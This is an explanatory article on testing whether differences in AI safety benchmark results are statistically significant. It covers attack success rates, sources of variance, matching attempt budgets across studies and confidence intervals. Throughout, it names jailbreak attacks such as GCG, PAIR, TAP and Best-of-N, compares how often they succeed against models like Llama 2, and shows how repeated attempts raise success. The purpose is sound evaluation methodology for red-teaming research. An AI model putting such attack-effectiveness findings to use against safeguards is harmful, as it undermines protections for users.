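# Testing whether differences between AI safety benchmark results are statistically significant

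## What a safety benchmark score is and what a significance test says about it

A safety benchmark is a set of harmful requests that researchers send to an AI model to measure how often it complies. Researchers use these benchmarks to compare models, attacks (methods for getting a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, also known as jailbreaks) and defences against those attacks. The usual result is an attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests for which a judge counts the attack as a success. When two rates differ, a statistical significance test helps researchers decide whether the gap is larger than chance alone would usually produce. The answer depends on what counts as chance, which depends on how the scores were produced.

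### From one prompt to a headline rate

A fictional benchmark has 200 harmful prompts. A research team uses it to compare two defences, A and B, for one target model, the model whose safety is being tested. The team runs the same attack on all 200 prompts, once with each defence. A judge, which can be a person, a keyword rule or another language model, decides whether each response is harmful. A prompt scores 1 if the judge finds the response harmful, which counts as a successful attack, and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate (ASR) for each defence is the mean of its 200 scores. Defence A lets 40 attacks through, an ASR of 20%, and defence B lets 26 through, an ASR of 13%. The difference is 7 percentage points, or 14 prompts.

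Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write this chain in symbols. A target model L turns a prompt P into a response R = L(P; φ), where φ stands for settings such as the system prompt and the sampling temperature, and a judge J maps the response and the prompt to 0 or 1. The prompts stand in for a distribution of goals that attackers might have, and the judge stands in for an ideal criterion of harm that nobody can apply directly. The ASR therefore estimates the probability that an attack on a goal from that distribution succeeds by the ideal criterion. This probability is called the estimand.

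Chouldechova and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of claim that papers tend to conflate. The claim that 40 is more than 26 is descriptive, and nobody can dispute it. The claim that defence B would also let fewer attacks through on other prompts of the same kind is inferential, and significance tests exist for claims of this sort. The claim that B is the better defence is evaluative. It also requires that the success rate capture what people mean by safety, which no significance test can establish.

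### Sources of variation behind the gap

Even if the two defences were equally good, the team would rarely measure identical rates. The rates can vary by chance with the choice of prompts, the sampling of responses, the random seeds used in training or attack, and the judge.

*Prompts.* Another 200 prompts on the same topics would contain a different mix of easy and hard cases.

*Responses.* Language models usually pick each next word at random from a probability distribution, so a model may refuse a prompt once and comply with it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a mean flip rate between refusal and compliance of 7.8% at temperature 0, the least random setting, and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Judging each prompt by a single response misclassified 7.6% of prompts. On a benchmark of 200 that would be about 15 prompts, roughly the size of the gap between A and B, although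 errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the total. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this cancelling on 100 prompts from the MaliciousInstruct benchmark. As they raised the temperature, the average success rate stayed mostly flat, except at the highest values, while the success probabilities of individual prompts became far more varied.

Training a defence involves random numbers, and so do many attacks. A seed determines those numbers. If the team retrained defence B with another seed, it would get a slightly different model with a slightly different true rate.

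A benchmark score also depends on the judge, since a stricter judge would return fewer successes. *CyclicJudge* (2026) splits the variance of scores on MT-Bench, a general chat benchmark, into parts due to the scenario, the generated response and the judge. Scenarios contribute the most variance to individual scores, but differences between judges account for more than 94% of the variance of the overall benchmark score at the default settings. A judge's bias affects every response, so adding scenarios does not average it out. MT-Bench scores rate quality, not harm, so the percentage may not carry over to safety benchmarks, but adding scenarios would not average out a judge's bias there either.

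A test over prompts covers only part of this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on prompt i as s = x + ε, where x is the average score the model would get on that prompt over many responses and ε is the luck of the particular response. With n prompts, the variance of the mean score is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n,

where Var(x) reflects the choice of prompts and E[σ²] is the average variance of the responses to a given prompt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise. Both show up in the spread of scores across prompts, and a test over prompts estimates chance variation from that spread. It therefore covers the choice of prompts and the sampling of responses, even when the team collects only one response per prompt.

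A training seed, by contrast, can shift results on many prompts in the same direction at once, and this shift can't be detected from the spread across prompts. The same is true of an attack seed that all prompts share, and of a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient. Judge errors that are independent across prompts do add to the spread. Suppose retraining would typically move B's true rate by 3 points. Chance variation over prompts and responses is about 2.4 points for B, so the combined variation is √(2.4² + 3²), or about 3.8 points. The team cannot estimate the variation from retraining with only one trained copy. Its test therefore supports a conclusion about these two trained defences under this attack run and this judge, but not about the two training methods in general.

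### The basic terms

The *standard error* is how much an estimate would typically vary if the team repeated the measurement on a fresh sample. For pass-or-fail scores, Miller gives the formula √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate. The standard error is therefore 2.8 points for defence A and 2.4 for defence B.

A *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The simplest version extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, which gives 14.5% to 25.5% for A and 8.3% to 17.7% for B. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer et al., 2025) argues against this version because it relies on many independent samples, which language model evaluations rarely provide.

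The *null hypothesis* is the assumption under test, here usually that the two true rates are equal. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that the calculation also assumes everything else the test requires, including that nobody chose the analysis because of its result. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is at most 0.05, but this cut-off has no special standing. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares two language models whose accuracy differs by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions. One standard version of the test gives p = 0.049 and another gives p = 0.054.

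*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. Researchers consider it when planning an evaluation. A benchmark with low power will often miss a real improvement, so a non-significant result from it is weak evidence that two methods perform alike.

Data are *paired* when both methods face the same prompts and the analyst compares the results prompt by prompt. They are *unpaired* when each method has its own prompts, or when only the totals are available. The fictional team has paired data, but the totals of 40 and 26 don't show how many prompts beat both defences. If all 26 prompts that beat B also beat A, the defences disagree on only 14 prompts. If no prompt beats both, they disagree on 66. The same 7-point gap can be statistically significant in one case and not in the other.

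Pairing usually helps because the same prompts tend to be hard for different methods. In Miller's formula, the variance of the difference is 2 Cov(x_A, x_B)/n lower than in the unpaired analysis, where the covariance measures how much the two sets of per-prompt averages rise and fall together. In his worked example, with evenly spread scores and a correlation of 0.5, pairing removes a third of the variance without requiring more data.

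### Two common misreadings

A p-value of 0.03 means that, if the two defences were equal, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur 3% of the time. Because the calculation assumes that the defences are equal, it cannot give the probability that they are. The two probabilities can differ widely. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 changes to a defence, 10 of which help, with a power of 80% and a cut-off of 0.05. It can expect 8 significant results from the changes that help and 4.5 from the 90 that do nothing. About 36% of its significant findings would then be false, even though each had a p-value of 0.05 or less.

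The American Statistical Association warned against this misreading in its 2016 statement on p-values. Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists the statement's six principles. Even so, the misreading is very common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. In one of them, only 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered both of two questions about whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability.

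Two results can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap, so the overlap between the intervals for A and B, from 14.5% to 17.7%, does not show that their difference is not significant. Greenland and colleagues give the example of two 95% intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, which overlap although the test of the difference gives p = 0.03. Independent errors partly offset each other, so the standard error of a difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is smaller than the sum SE_A + SE_B that a reader implicitly uses when checking for overlap. With paired data it is often smaller still. If two 95% intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant at the 0.05 level, but if they do, the analyst has to compute an interval for the difference itself.

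### A sample of prompts or a fixed list

Miller's formulas assume that the questions in a benchmark are a random draw from a large, unseen population of questions. If so, a significant gap between A and B is evidence about prompts the team never tried, which is usually what a developer choosing a defence wants to know about.

Benchmark authors usually write their prompts, collect them or take them from older sets rather than drawing them that way. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises a review of 445 benchmark papers by Bean and colleagues, which found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever material is easy to get. The population for such a benchmark is hypothetical. It consists of more prompts of the kind its authors would have collected, so a significant result does not extend to attackers with other goals.

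The alternative is to treat the 200 prompts as a fixed list and ask only about them. Kotawala holds that the gap is then a fixed quantity and no hypothesis test is needed. This is right if the responses are deterministic, or if the question concerns only the responses already collected. But if the model samples its responses, rerunning the same list can give a different gap. Ye (2026) analyzes this case in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*. Each prompt has its own success probability, and a repeat of the evaluation would use the same prompts, so sampling noise comes only from the randomness of the responses, not from differences in difficulty between prompts.

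The size of that randomness depends on the prompts. If 40 prompts always succeed against defence A and 160 never do, every rerun gives exactly 20%. If 80 prompts succeed half the time and 120 never do, the expected rate is also 20%, but reruns have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The usual formula gives 2.8 points in both cases, so it overestimates the variation between reruns of a fixed list.

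A significance test can still be meaningful when the list of prompts is fixed but the responses are sampled. If A and B had the same success probability on every prompt, then whenever exactly one of them let the attack through, it would be equally likely to be A or B. A strongly lopsided split is therefore evidence that the defences differ on at least some of these 200 prompts, but it doesn't show whether they differ on others.

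*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the two targets *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of test items, and *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all potential items similar to them. The same distinction applies to an ASR. The report's data come from 22 language models on three general benchmarks. For one of these, the science test GPQA-Diamond, NIST's *New Report* shows that the usual standard error gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but much too wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Two papers can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same scores without an arithmetical mistake in either, so a paper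 that reports a test should name its target.

### Which test fits which data

Which test to use depends on the type of per-prompt score, whether the data are paired, and what the team repeated. The table lists the usual starting points for independent prompts. Related prompts, such as variants or translations of one request, need a further adjustment.

| Per-prompt score | Data | Repetition | Usual starting point |
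|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Paired | One run | McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where the methods disagree |
| Pass or fail | Unpaired | One run | Two-proportion test, or Fisher's exact test for small counts |
| Graded | Paired | One run | Paired t-test or paired bootstrap (resampling the prompts) for the mean difference; Wilcoxon signed-rank test for the ranked differences |
| Graded | Unpaired | One run | Welch's t-test for means; Mann–Whitney test for ranks |
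| Either | Paired | Several responses per prompt | Average the scores for each prompt, then analyse the averages as graded paired data |
| Either | Paired | Several training or attack seeds | Compute the gap for each seed and include the variation between seeds |

A team that runs each of its 200 prompts five times has 1,000 verdicts for each defence, but still only 200 prompts. Miller points out that several answers to one question are not independent draws. A standard error that treats all 1,000 verdicts as independent is therefore wrong for generalizing to the population of prompts, and is typically too small.

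## Checking that two success rates measure the same thing

Two success rates can differ by more than chance because they measure different things, and a significance test will not detect this. Suppose the fictional team had allowed ten attempts per prompt against defence A and one against defence B. The gap would probably be wider than 7 points and the p-value smaller, but the extra attempts alone could explain the gap. A larger benchmark would not help, because adding prompts reduces the standard error without fixing the mismatch. So the team has to check what each rate measures before choosing a test.

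### Comparing estimands

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the problem with a hypothetical clinical trial. After three years, 40% of patients on the standard treatment are alive, compared with 65% of those on a new one. A statistician would test whether that difference is significant. But if the 65% referred to survival after two years, no test could make the comparison valid, because more patients survive two years than three under any treatment. The two percentages would be estimates of different quantities (estimands), even if each estimate was excellent.

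Clinical researchers have a formal procedure for avoiding this mistake. *The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury et al., 2025) lists five components that define an estimand, the quantity a study aims to estimate, including the population, the treatments and the endpoint. The framework comes from a guideline by ICH, the international body that harmonises rules for drug trials, which asks researchers to define the estimand first and then choose a statistical analysis that matches it.

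For jailbreaks, Chouldechova and colleagues propose a *probabilistic threat model*, which adds the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and may use, to the distribution of goals and the ideal criterion of harm. An aggregation rule then turns the results of several attempts into one result per goal. Despite the name, the "attack success rate" in a paper is usually the share of goals that the attacker reaches, not the share of attacks that succeed. A more lenient aggregation rule can therefore raise the rate even if the attack itself is no better.

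A comparison of two success rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first is *conceptual coherence*, which means that comparing the estimands (the true quantities the rates are meant to estimate) would answer the question if their exact values were known. Comparing one group's two-year survival with another's three-year survival fails this condition. The second is *measurement validity*, which means that each observed rate accurately measures its estimand. A comparison fails this condition if the judge makes more errors on one model's responses than on another's, or if the prompts are badly chosen.

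In a large comparison of jailbreaks, Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for requests about political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took these rates as evidence that the models broke OpenAI's usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts in this category against the policy probably in force at the time. Complying with one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Many were only questions about whether the model could do something. Even a narrow confidence interval around 80% would not have shown whether the responses broke the policy.

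Success rates for different categories of harm can also be hard to compare, because benchmark authors rarely calibrate the difficulty of their prompts. The prompts may be easy for adult content and hard for hate speech, so a higher rate in one category may reflect the prompts rather than the model. The comparison makes sense if the prompts in each category are sampled from what real users send, because the rates then describe how often the deployed model complies with each kind of request.

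### How the number of attempts changes the quantity

If an attack succeeds on a given prompt with probability p per attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

The term (1 − p)^K is the probability that all K attempts fail. If p = 0.01, the probability of at least one success is 1% with one attempt, about 60% with 90 attempts, and about 98% with 392, even though the attack is no more likely to succeed on the 392nd attempt than on the first. The success rate on one attempt and the success rate within 392 attempts are therefore different quantities, as two-year and three-year survival are.

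The formula applies to a single prompt, so using it on a whole benchmark requires each prompt's success probability. Suppose three benchmarks of 200 prompts each have a 20% success rate on one attempt. In the first, every prompt succeeds 20% of the time, and ten attempts raise the rate to 89%. In the second, 80 prompts succeed half the time and the others never do, so ten attempts raise the rate to 40%. In the third, 40 prompts always succeed and 160 never do, so the rate stays at 20% no matter how many attempts are made. Putting the average rate into the formula gives 89% for all three benchmarks. Using the average overestimates the success rate over repeated attempts whenever prompts differ in difficulty.

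Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model these differences with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities with two shape parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, the expected success rate is then approximately

1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integer values. The second term is the share of prompts that still resist after N attempts. How fast it shrinks depends on α, which is small when many prompts have success probabilities close to zero. With α = 0.4, ten times as many attempts leave about 40% as many resistant prompts. With α = 0.1, they leave about 79%.

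The ranking of two attacks can therefore change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues tested attacks on GPT-4.1-mini with prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and found that one attack had a lower success rate than another on a single attempt but a higher one by 15 attempts. They also used 100 attempts per prompt to predict the rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Such a prediction could help a reader compare two sources that used different numbers of attempts, but it requires results for individual prompts and applies only to independent attempts. It doesn't cover the many attacks that revise each attempt based on the last response.

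### Published comparisons with unequal attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues trace one published result to this mismatch. Huang and colleagues had reported success rates of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, two attacks on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. On a benchmark of 100 prompts, a gap that wide would be at least eight standard errors and would be significant on any test. However, they had generated only one response per prompt for GCG. For Generation Exploitation, they had generated 392 responses per prompt, 8 under each of 49 model settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response would therefore almost always count as a success for Generation Exploitation but almost never for GCG.

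The published figures cannot establish whether Generation Exploitation is the weaker attack. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the 500 candidate prompts that GCG produces on the way to its final one, and counting a success if any of them works.

They also reran part of the original experiment with 49 responses per prompt under every setting. The average success rate stayed mostly flat as the temperature rose, but on the 13-billion-parameter model, the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses still rose. Many prompts had gone from almost no chance of success to a small chance, which hardly affects a single attempt but greatly raises the chance of at least one success in 49. On the 7-billion-parameter chat model, the success rate for single responses also rose more clearly, so the settings themselves may have some effect on that model.

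In the third case, Chu and colleagues had counted an attack as successful if any of about 50 attempts worked, but had sent the unmodified prompts, which served as the baseline, only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of the 160 published prompts, without any attack, from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model at temperature 2.0. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 attacks in the original study had reached 88%, and most had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these rates are not directly comparable. But giving the baseline only one attempt clearly made the attacks look more effective than they were.

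Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, obtained a similar result at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. They sent 50 unmodified requests to the same Llama 2 model 100 times each. No request succeeded with a single response, but half did with 100, according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. Under a keyword rule based only on refusal phrases, the figure was 100%, partly because the rule accepted incoherent text. One author's informal reading gave about 42%. Repetition raised the success rate under all three measures, but the size of the rate depends heavily on how success is defined.

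### A ranking that reverses

The same study shows how much a ranking can change with the attempts allowed. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks, DeepInception and rewriting, on Vicuna-7B, varying the number and arrangement of attempts but keeping the same 50 requests and judge.

| Attack | Original procedure | Original ASR | Revised procedure | Revised ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Five searches of up to five rounds | 64% | One search of up to five rounds | 16% |
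| DeepInception | One response | 32% | Five responses | 66% |

Rewriting went from leading by 32 points to trailing by 50. The experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of attempts, because rewriting's maximum number of responses fell from 25 to 5 while its starting points also fell from five to one, which limits the range of prompts it can explore. Nguyen and colleagues ran each procedure only once and do not claim statistical significance. A gap of 25 requests out of 50 is too large to attribute to the choice of prompts, but one run of each procedure is not enough to estimate how much either rate would vary between runs.

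The attempt formula also overestimates DeepInception's success rate. If every request had a 32% chance of success on each attempt, 85% of requests would succeed at least once in five independent attempts. The observed rate was 66%, as one would expect if some requests are much harder than others.

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner demonstration because it changed only the number of calls to the target model. It ran each attack with up to 100 calls per request, stopped at the first success, and recorded which call succeeded. The success rate for any smaller budget is then the share of requests on which the attack succeeded within that many calls, so a single run gives the success rate at every budget up to 100. On 200 HarmBench requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the attack TAP led another, Best-of-N, by 60.5% to 43.5% at 5 calls. At 100 calls, Best-of-N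 led by 96.0% to 91.5%.

Best-of-N may not really be ahead at 100 calls, because its lead of nine requests is less than two standard errors if the data are treated as unpaired. The disappearance of TAP's 17-point lead is much harder to attribute to chance.

He and colleagues also ranked eight attacks by their average success rate over five target models on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 requests. PAIR came last with one call, third with 5 and sixth with 100. TAP was second up to 10 calls, level with Best-of-N at 30 and behind it at 50. Not every comparison depends on the budget, however. ReNeLLM ranked first at all six budgets listed, rising from 40.4% with one call to 99.4% with 100, which is far better evidence for the attack than a lead at a single budget.

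### Which resource to hold equal

Attacks that make the same number of attempts can use different amounts of computation. Some use a second language model to write their prompts, and a count of calls to the target leaves out calls to this helper model. In one of the comparisons by He and colleagues, ReNeLLM needed one call to the target to reach a 60% success rate, but an average of 17.5 calls to its helper. PAIR needed 13 calls to the target and about 7 to the helper. Which attack is more efficient therefore depends on which calls are counted.

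*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) argues for measuring the computation an attack uses, because fixed query budgets hide very large differences in the computation needed to break different defences. Within a single model, this varied up to about fivefold between categories of harm. He et al. prefer to count calls to the target, because outsiders can count calls exactly but can only estimate the computation inside a commercial model, and because a provider may suspend an account that sends too many suspicious requests.

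Which resource to hold fixed when comparing success rates depends on the attacker being considered. For someone attacking a commercial service, access to the target is probably the scarcest resource. Someone running an open model on their own hardware has unlimited access and would care more about computation. A paper should fix one resource, report the others, and where possible give results for several amounts of the fixed resource.

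Another option is to include the attacker's effort in the score. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives a full point to an attack that succeeds at the first query and less to one that needs more, with a discount that grows with the square of the number of extra steps. This changes the estimand again, because the score is no longer the probability of success. The size of the discount is a judgement about how much extra queries should count against an attack. The data also become graded instead of pass-or-fail, which calls for a different test. Nguyen and colleagues would rather report success and effort separately, since a single figure doesn't show how much each contributes.

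### What to match before testing

Before running a test, a researcher should check five conditions.

| Condition | What should be the same |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The list of requests, and whether either method was tuned on them |
| Attempts allowed | The maximum number of responses per prompt, including refusals, blocked responses and warm-up attempts |
| Stopping rule | Whether an attack stops at the first success, and which judge decides that |
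| Model settings | Model version, system prompt, temperature and maximum response length |
| Success criterion | The judge, the score threshold and the rule for combining several attempts |

The number of attempts behind a success rate can be ambiguous. In the main experiment by Nguyen et al., PAIR could generate up to nine responses per request, but the final selection was among only three. This could reasonably be described as nine attempts or three, and the two descriptions imply different estimands. Some attacks also have a limited number of distinct attempts. An attack that consists of eight fixed templates gains nothing from a ninth call if the target model answers deterministically, so He et al. report its success rate after eight calls and use that rate for every larger budget.

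Two papers can use the same name for different rules for combining attempts. Suppose an attack has two templates, where one works on 30 of 100 prompts and the other works on a different 30. The success rate is 60% if a prompt counts as broken when either template works, but 30% if the paper reports only the better template's rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found the label "Top-1" used for both rules. When researchers also pick the best template using the same prompts they report results on, the reported rate will tend to overstate how well that template works on new prompts.

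Both success rates should estimate comparable quantities. Using the same procedure for both is usually the easiest way to achieve this, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a system for Canada, where a fair test of toxic speech needs different prompts in English and French but a shared definition of toxicity. Rerunning the same benchmark on a new version of a model, however, is misleading if the developer has since trained on the benchmark's questions.

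Researchers can rarely correct a mismatch in how two success rates were measured after the experiments are done. Chouldechova and colleagues often found that papers defined success ambiguously and that the published code omitted the calculation, and they had to run new experiments because the existing logs lacked detail. A team that saves every response and verdict in order can later compute the rate at any smaller budget. If a published comparison lacks this information, readers can conclude only that the reported numbers differ, whatever the p-value.

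### When no rate is needed

Researchers do not always need a matched comparison. Red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, traditionally looked for examples of failures rather than measuring how often they occur. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this as a kind of existence proof and exempt it from their criticism. One confirmed case is enough to show that a model can produce a certain harmful answer, whether it took one attempt or 392. A developer can run each attack with whatever budget and settings suit it best, and can start fixing the problem without knowing which attack is stronger.

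An unsuccessful search for an attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. If an attack has a 1% chance of success per attempt on a prompt, 90 independent attempts will all fail about 40% of the time.

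## Putting a confidence interval on a single rate

The usual 95% confidence interval for a success rate, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works well for middling rates on large benchmarks but badly near 0% and 100%. Safety tests often produce these extreme rates, because a good defence stops almost every attack and a weak one stops almost none. Several better intervals are no harder to compute.

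### The usual interval and its weak step

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability θ on a prompt drawn at random, and a team sees x successes on n independent prompts. Each score is 0 or 1 and has variance θ(1 − θ), so the observed rate p̂ = x/n has variance θ(1 − θ)/n. By the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent scores roughly follows a normal distribution. A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so in about 95% of evaluations

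|p̂ − θ| ≤ 1.96 √(θ(1 − θ)/n).

The right-hand side contains θ, which nobody knows. The usual solution is to put the observed rate in its place:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

Statisticians call this the Wald interval. Replacing θ with p̂ matters little near 50%, where p̂(1 − p̂) barely changes with p̂, but it makes the interval much less reliable near 0 and 1. If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. A defence with a true rate of 2% would give this result in about 13% of evaluations with 100 prompts, so the nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate at most about 87% of the time. The formula can also give impossible values. For 3 successes in 100, the interval runs from −0.3% to 6.3%.

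An interval's *coverage* is the share of repeated evaluations in which it contains the true rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the exact coverage of the 95% Wald interval and found that it changes erratically. With n = 100, coverage is 95.2% for a true rate of 10.6% but 91.1% for a true rate of 10.7%. More data can reduce coverage. With a true rate of 0.5%, it rises to 94.5% at n = 591 and then drops to 79.2% at n = 592.

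The drop comes from evaluations with exactly one success, which occur about 15% of the time. The upper limit of their interval is just above the true rate of 0.5% at 591 prompts and just below it at 592, so at 592 all of these intervals miss the true rate. Such jumps occur because the number of successes must be a whole number.

Brown and colleagues show that a rule textbooks often give for using the Wald interval is unreliable. The rule requires the expected numbers of successes and failures to both be at least 5, or at least 10 in stricter versions. Even with the threshold of 10, coverage can fall to 92.6% or lower for some true rates, no matter how large the benchmark.

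### Three better intervals

The *Wilson interval*, from 1927, avoids the substitution. It keeps θ in the standard error and includes every value of θ that satisfies the first inequality above. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ, and its two solutions are the limits:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval.

For 4 successes in 50, p̂ is 0.08 and z² is 3.84. The first two terms add up to 0.118, the term after the ± sign is 0.084, and the divisor is 1.077. The limits are 0.034/1.077 and 0.203/1.077, or about 3% and 19%. The middle of the interval is 11%, not 8%, because the formula pulls the estimate towards 50%. This is close to adding two successes and two failures to the data. The Agresti–Coull interval adds them and then applies the Wald formula. Brown and colleagues recommend it for samples of more than 40 because it is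 simple, and recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for smaller samples.

The *Clopper–Pearson interval* uses the binomial distribution directly, without a normal approximation. Its upper limit is the true rate at which x or fewer successes would have a probability of 2.5%. Its lower limit is the rate at which x or more successes would have that probability. Software finds both limits from the beta distribution. If B(q; a, b) is the value below which a share q of the Beta(a, b) distribution lies, the limits are

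B(0.025; x, n − x + 1) and B(0.975; x + 1, n − x).

With no successes the lower limit is 0, and with no failures the upper limit is 1. Coverage is at least 95% for every true rate, but the interval is usually wider than necessary. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) calls the interval the correct choice when being conservative is essential, but not in most practical cases.

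The third option is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution of which rates are plausible before the test, and updates it with the data. If all rates are equally plausible beforehand, the updated distribution (the posterior) is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x), and the 95% *credible interval* runs from B(0.025; 1 + x, 1 + n − x) to B(0.975; 1 + x, 1 + n − x). A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, adds ½ instead of 1 to each count. Unlike a confidence interval, a 95% credible interval can be read as having a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the prior and the data.

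| Result | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Beta posterior, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0.0% to 0.0% | 0.0% to 3.7% | 0.0% to 3.6% | 0.0% to 3.6% |
| 4 of 50 | 0.5% to 15.5% | 3.2% to 18.8% | 2.2% to 19.2% | 3.3% to 18.9% |
| 30 of 100 | 21.0% to 39.0% | 21.9% to 39.6% | 21.2% to 40.0% | 21.9% to 39.6% |

For 30 successes in 100, all four methods agree to within about a percentage point. For 4 in 50, the Wald interval's lower limit is almost zero and its upper limit is about three percentage points too low, which makes the defence look better than the data justify.

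The Wilson intervals for 4 of 50 and 30 of 100 have similar widths, 16 and 18 points, but the interval for 4 of 50 is less informative because it is much wider relative to the rate. Its upper limit is about six times its lower limit, compared with less than twice for 30 of 100. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) argues that a margin of error should be judged against the size of the rate for this reason. A margin of 3 points is narrow for a rate around 50% but too wide to be very informative for a rate of 1%.

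None of the three intervals is perfect near 0% or 100%. Brown and colleagues describe sharp dips in the Wilson interval's coverage there. With one success in 100, for example, its lower limit is 0.18%. If the true rate is 0.17%, about 16% of evaluations will contain at least one success, and their intervals will all lie above the true rate. For a low attack success rate, this error is cautious because it makes the defence look worse than it is. For a rate near 100%, the upper limit can instead be too low.

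The unmodified Bayesian interval never contains a true rate of exactly 0%, because its lower limit is slightly above zero even when there are no successes. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) describes a common fix for the Jeffreys interval, which is to set the lower limit to 0 when there are no successes and the upper limit to 1 when there are no failures.

The Wilson interval is a sensible default for most safety benchmarks. It has a closed-form formula, needs no prior, and never has zero width. Clopper–Pearson suits a claim that must hold in the worst case, such as a stated maximum rate in a safety report. The Bayesian interval suits a team that wants to state the probability that the true rate lies within a given range, or that has earlier data worth including.

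### The dispute over the central limit theorem

Miller recommends computing standard errors with the central limit theorem for any evaluation with many questions. He considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. To bootstrap a success rate, an analyst draws n scores at random with replacement from the n observed scores, recomputes the rate, and repeats the process thousands of times. The 95% confidence interval spans the middle 95% of the recomputed rates.

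Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept CLT-based intervals for benchmarks with thousands of items but argue that they understate uncertainty below a few hundred. They tested this on simulated data, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 datasets. For each dataset they computed intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, then counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. They repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds.

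At 100 items, the nominal 95% CLT intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to it even in small samples.

The 92.5% figure is an average over all true rates, including the many middling ones for which the Wald interval works fairly well. For a defence with a true rate of 2%, the shortfall at 100 prompts is much larger, as the calculation above shows. The main simulation also favoured the Bayesian method, because it drew its true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals became too wide in small samples, but the problem faded fairly quickly with more data.

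Arawjo (2026) ran a similar test in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* while developing evalstats, a Python package for small evaluations. For pass-or-fail data, he simulated 12 true pass rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 datasets for each combination of rate and sample size. The table gives the average coverage of nominal 95% intervals at three of the sample sizes.

| Method | 15 items | 50 items | 100 items |
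|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 87.8% | 91.4% |
| Wald | 69.1% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.2% | 94.6% |

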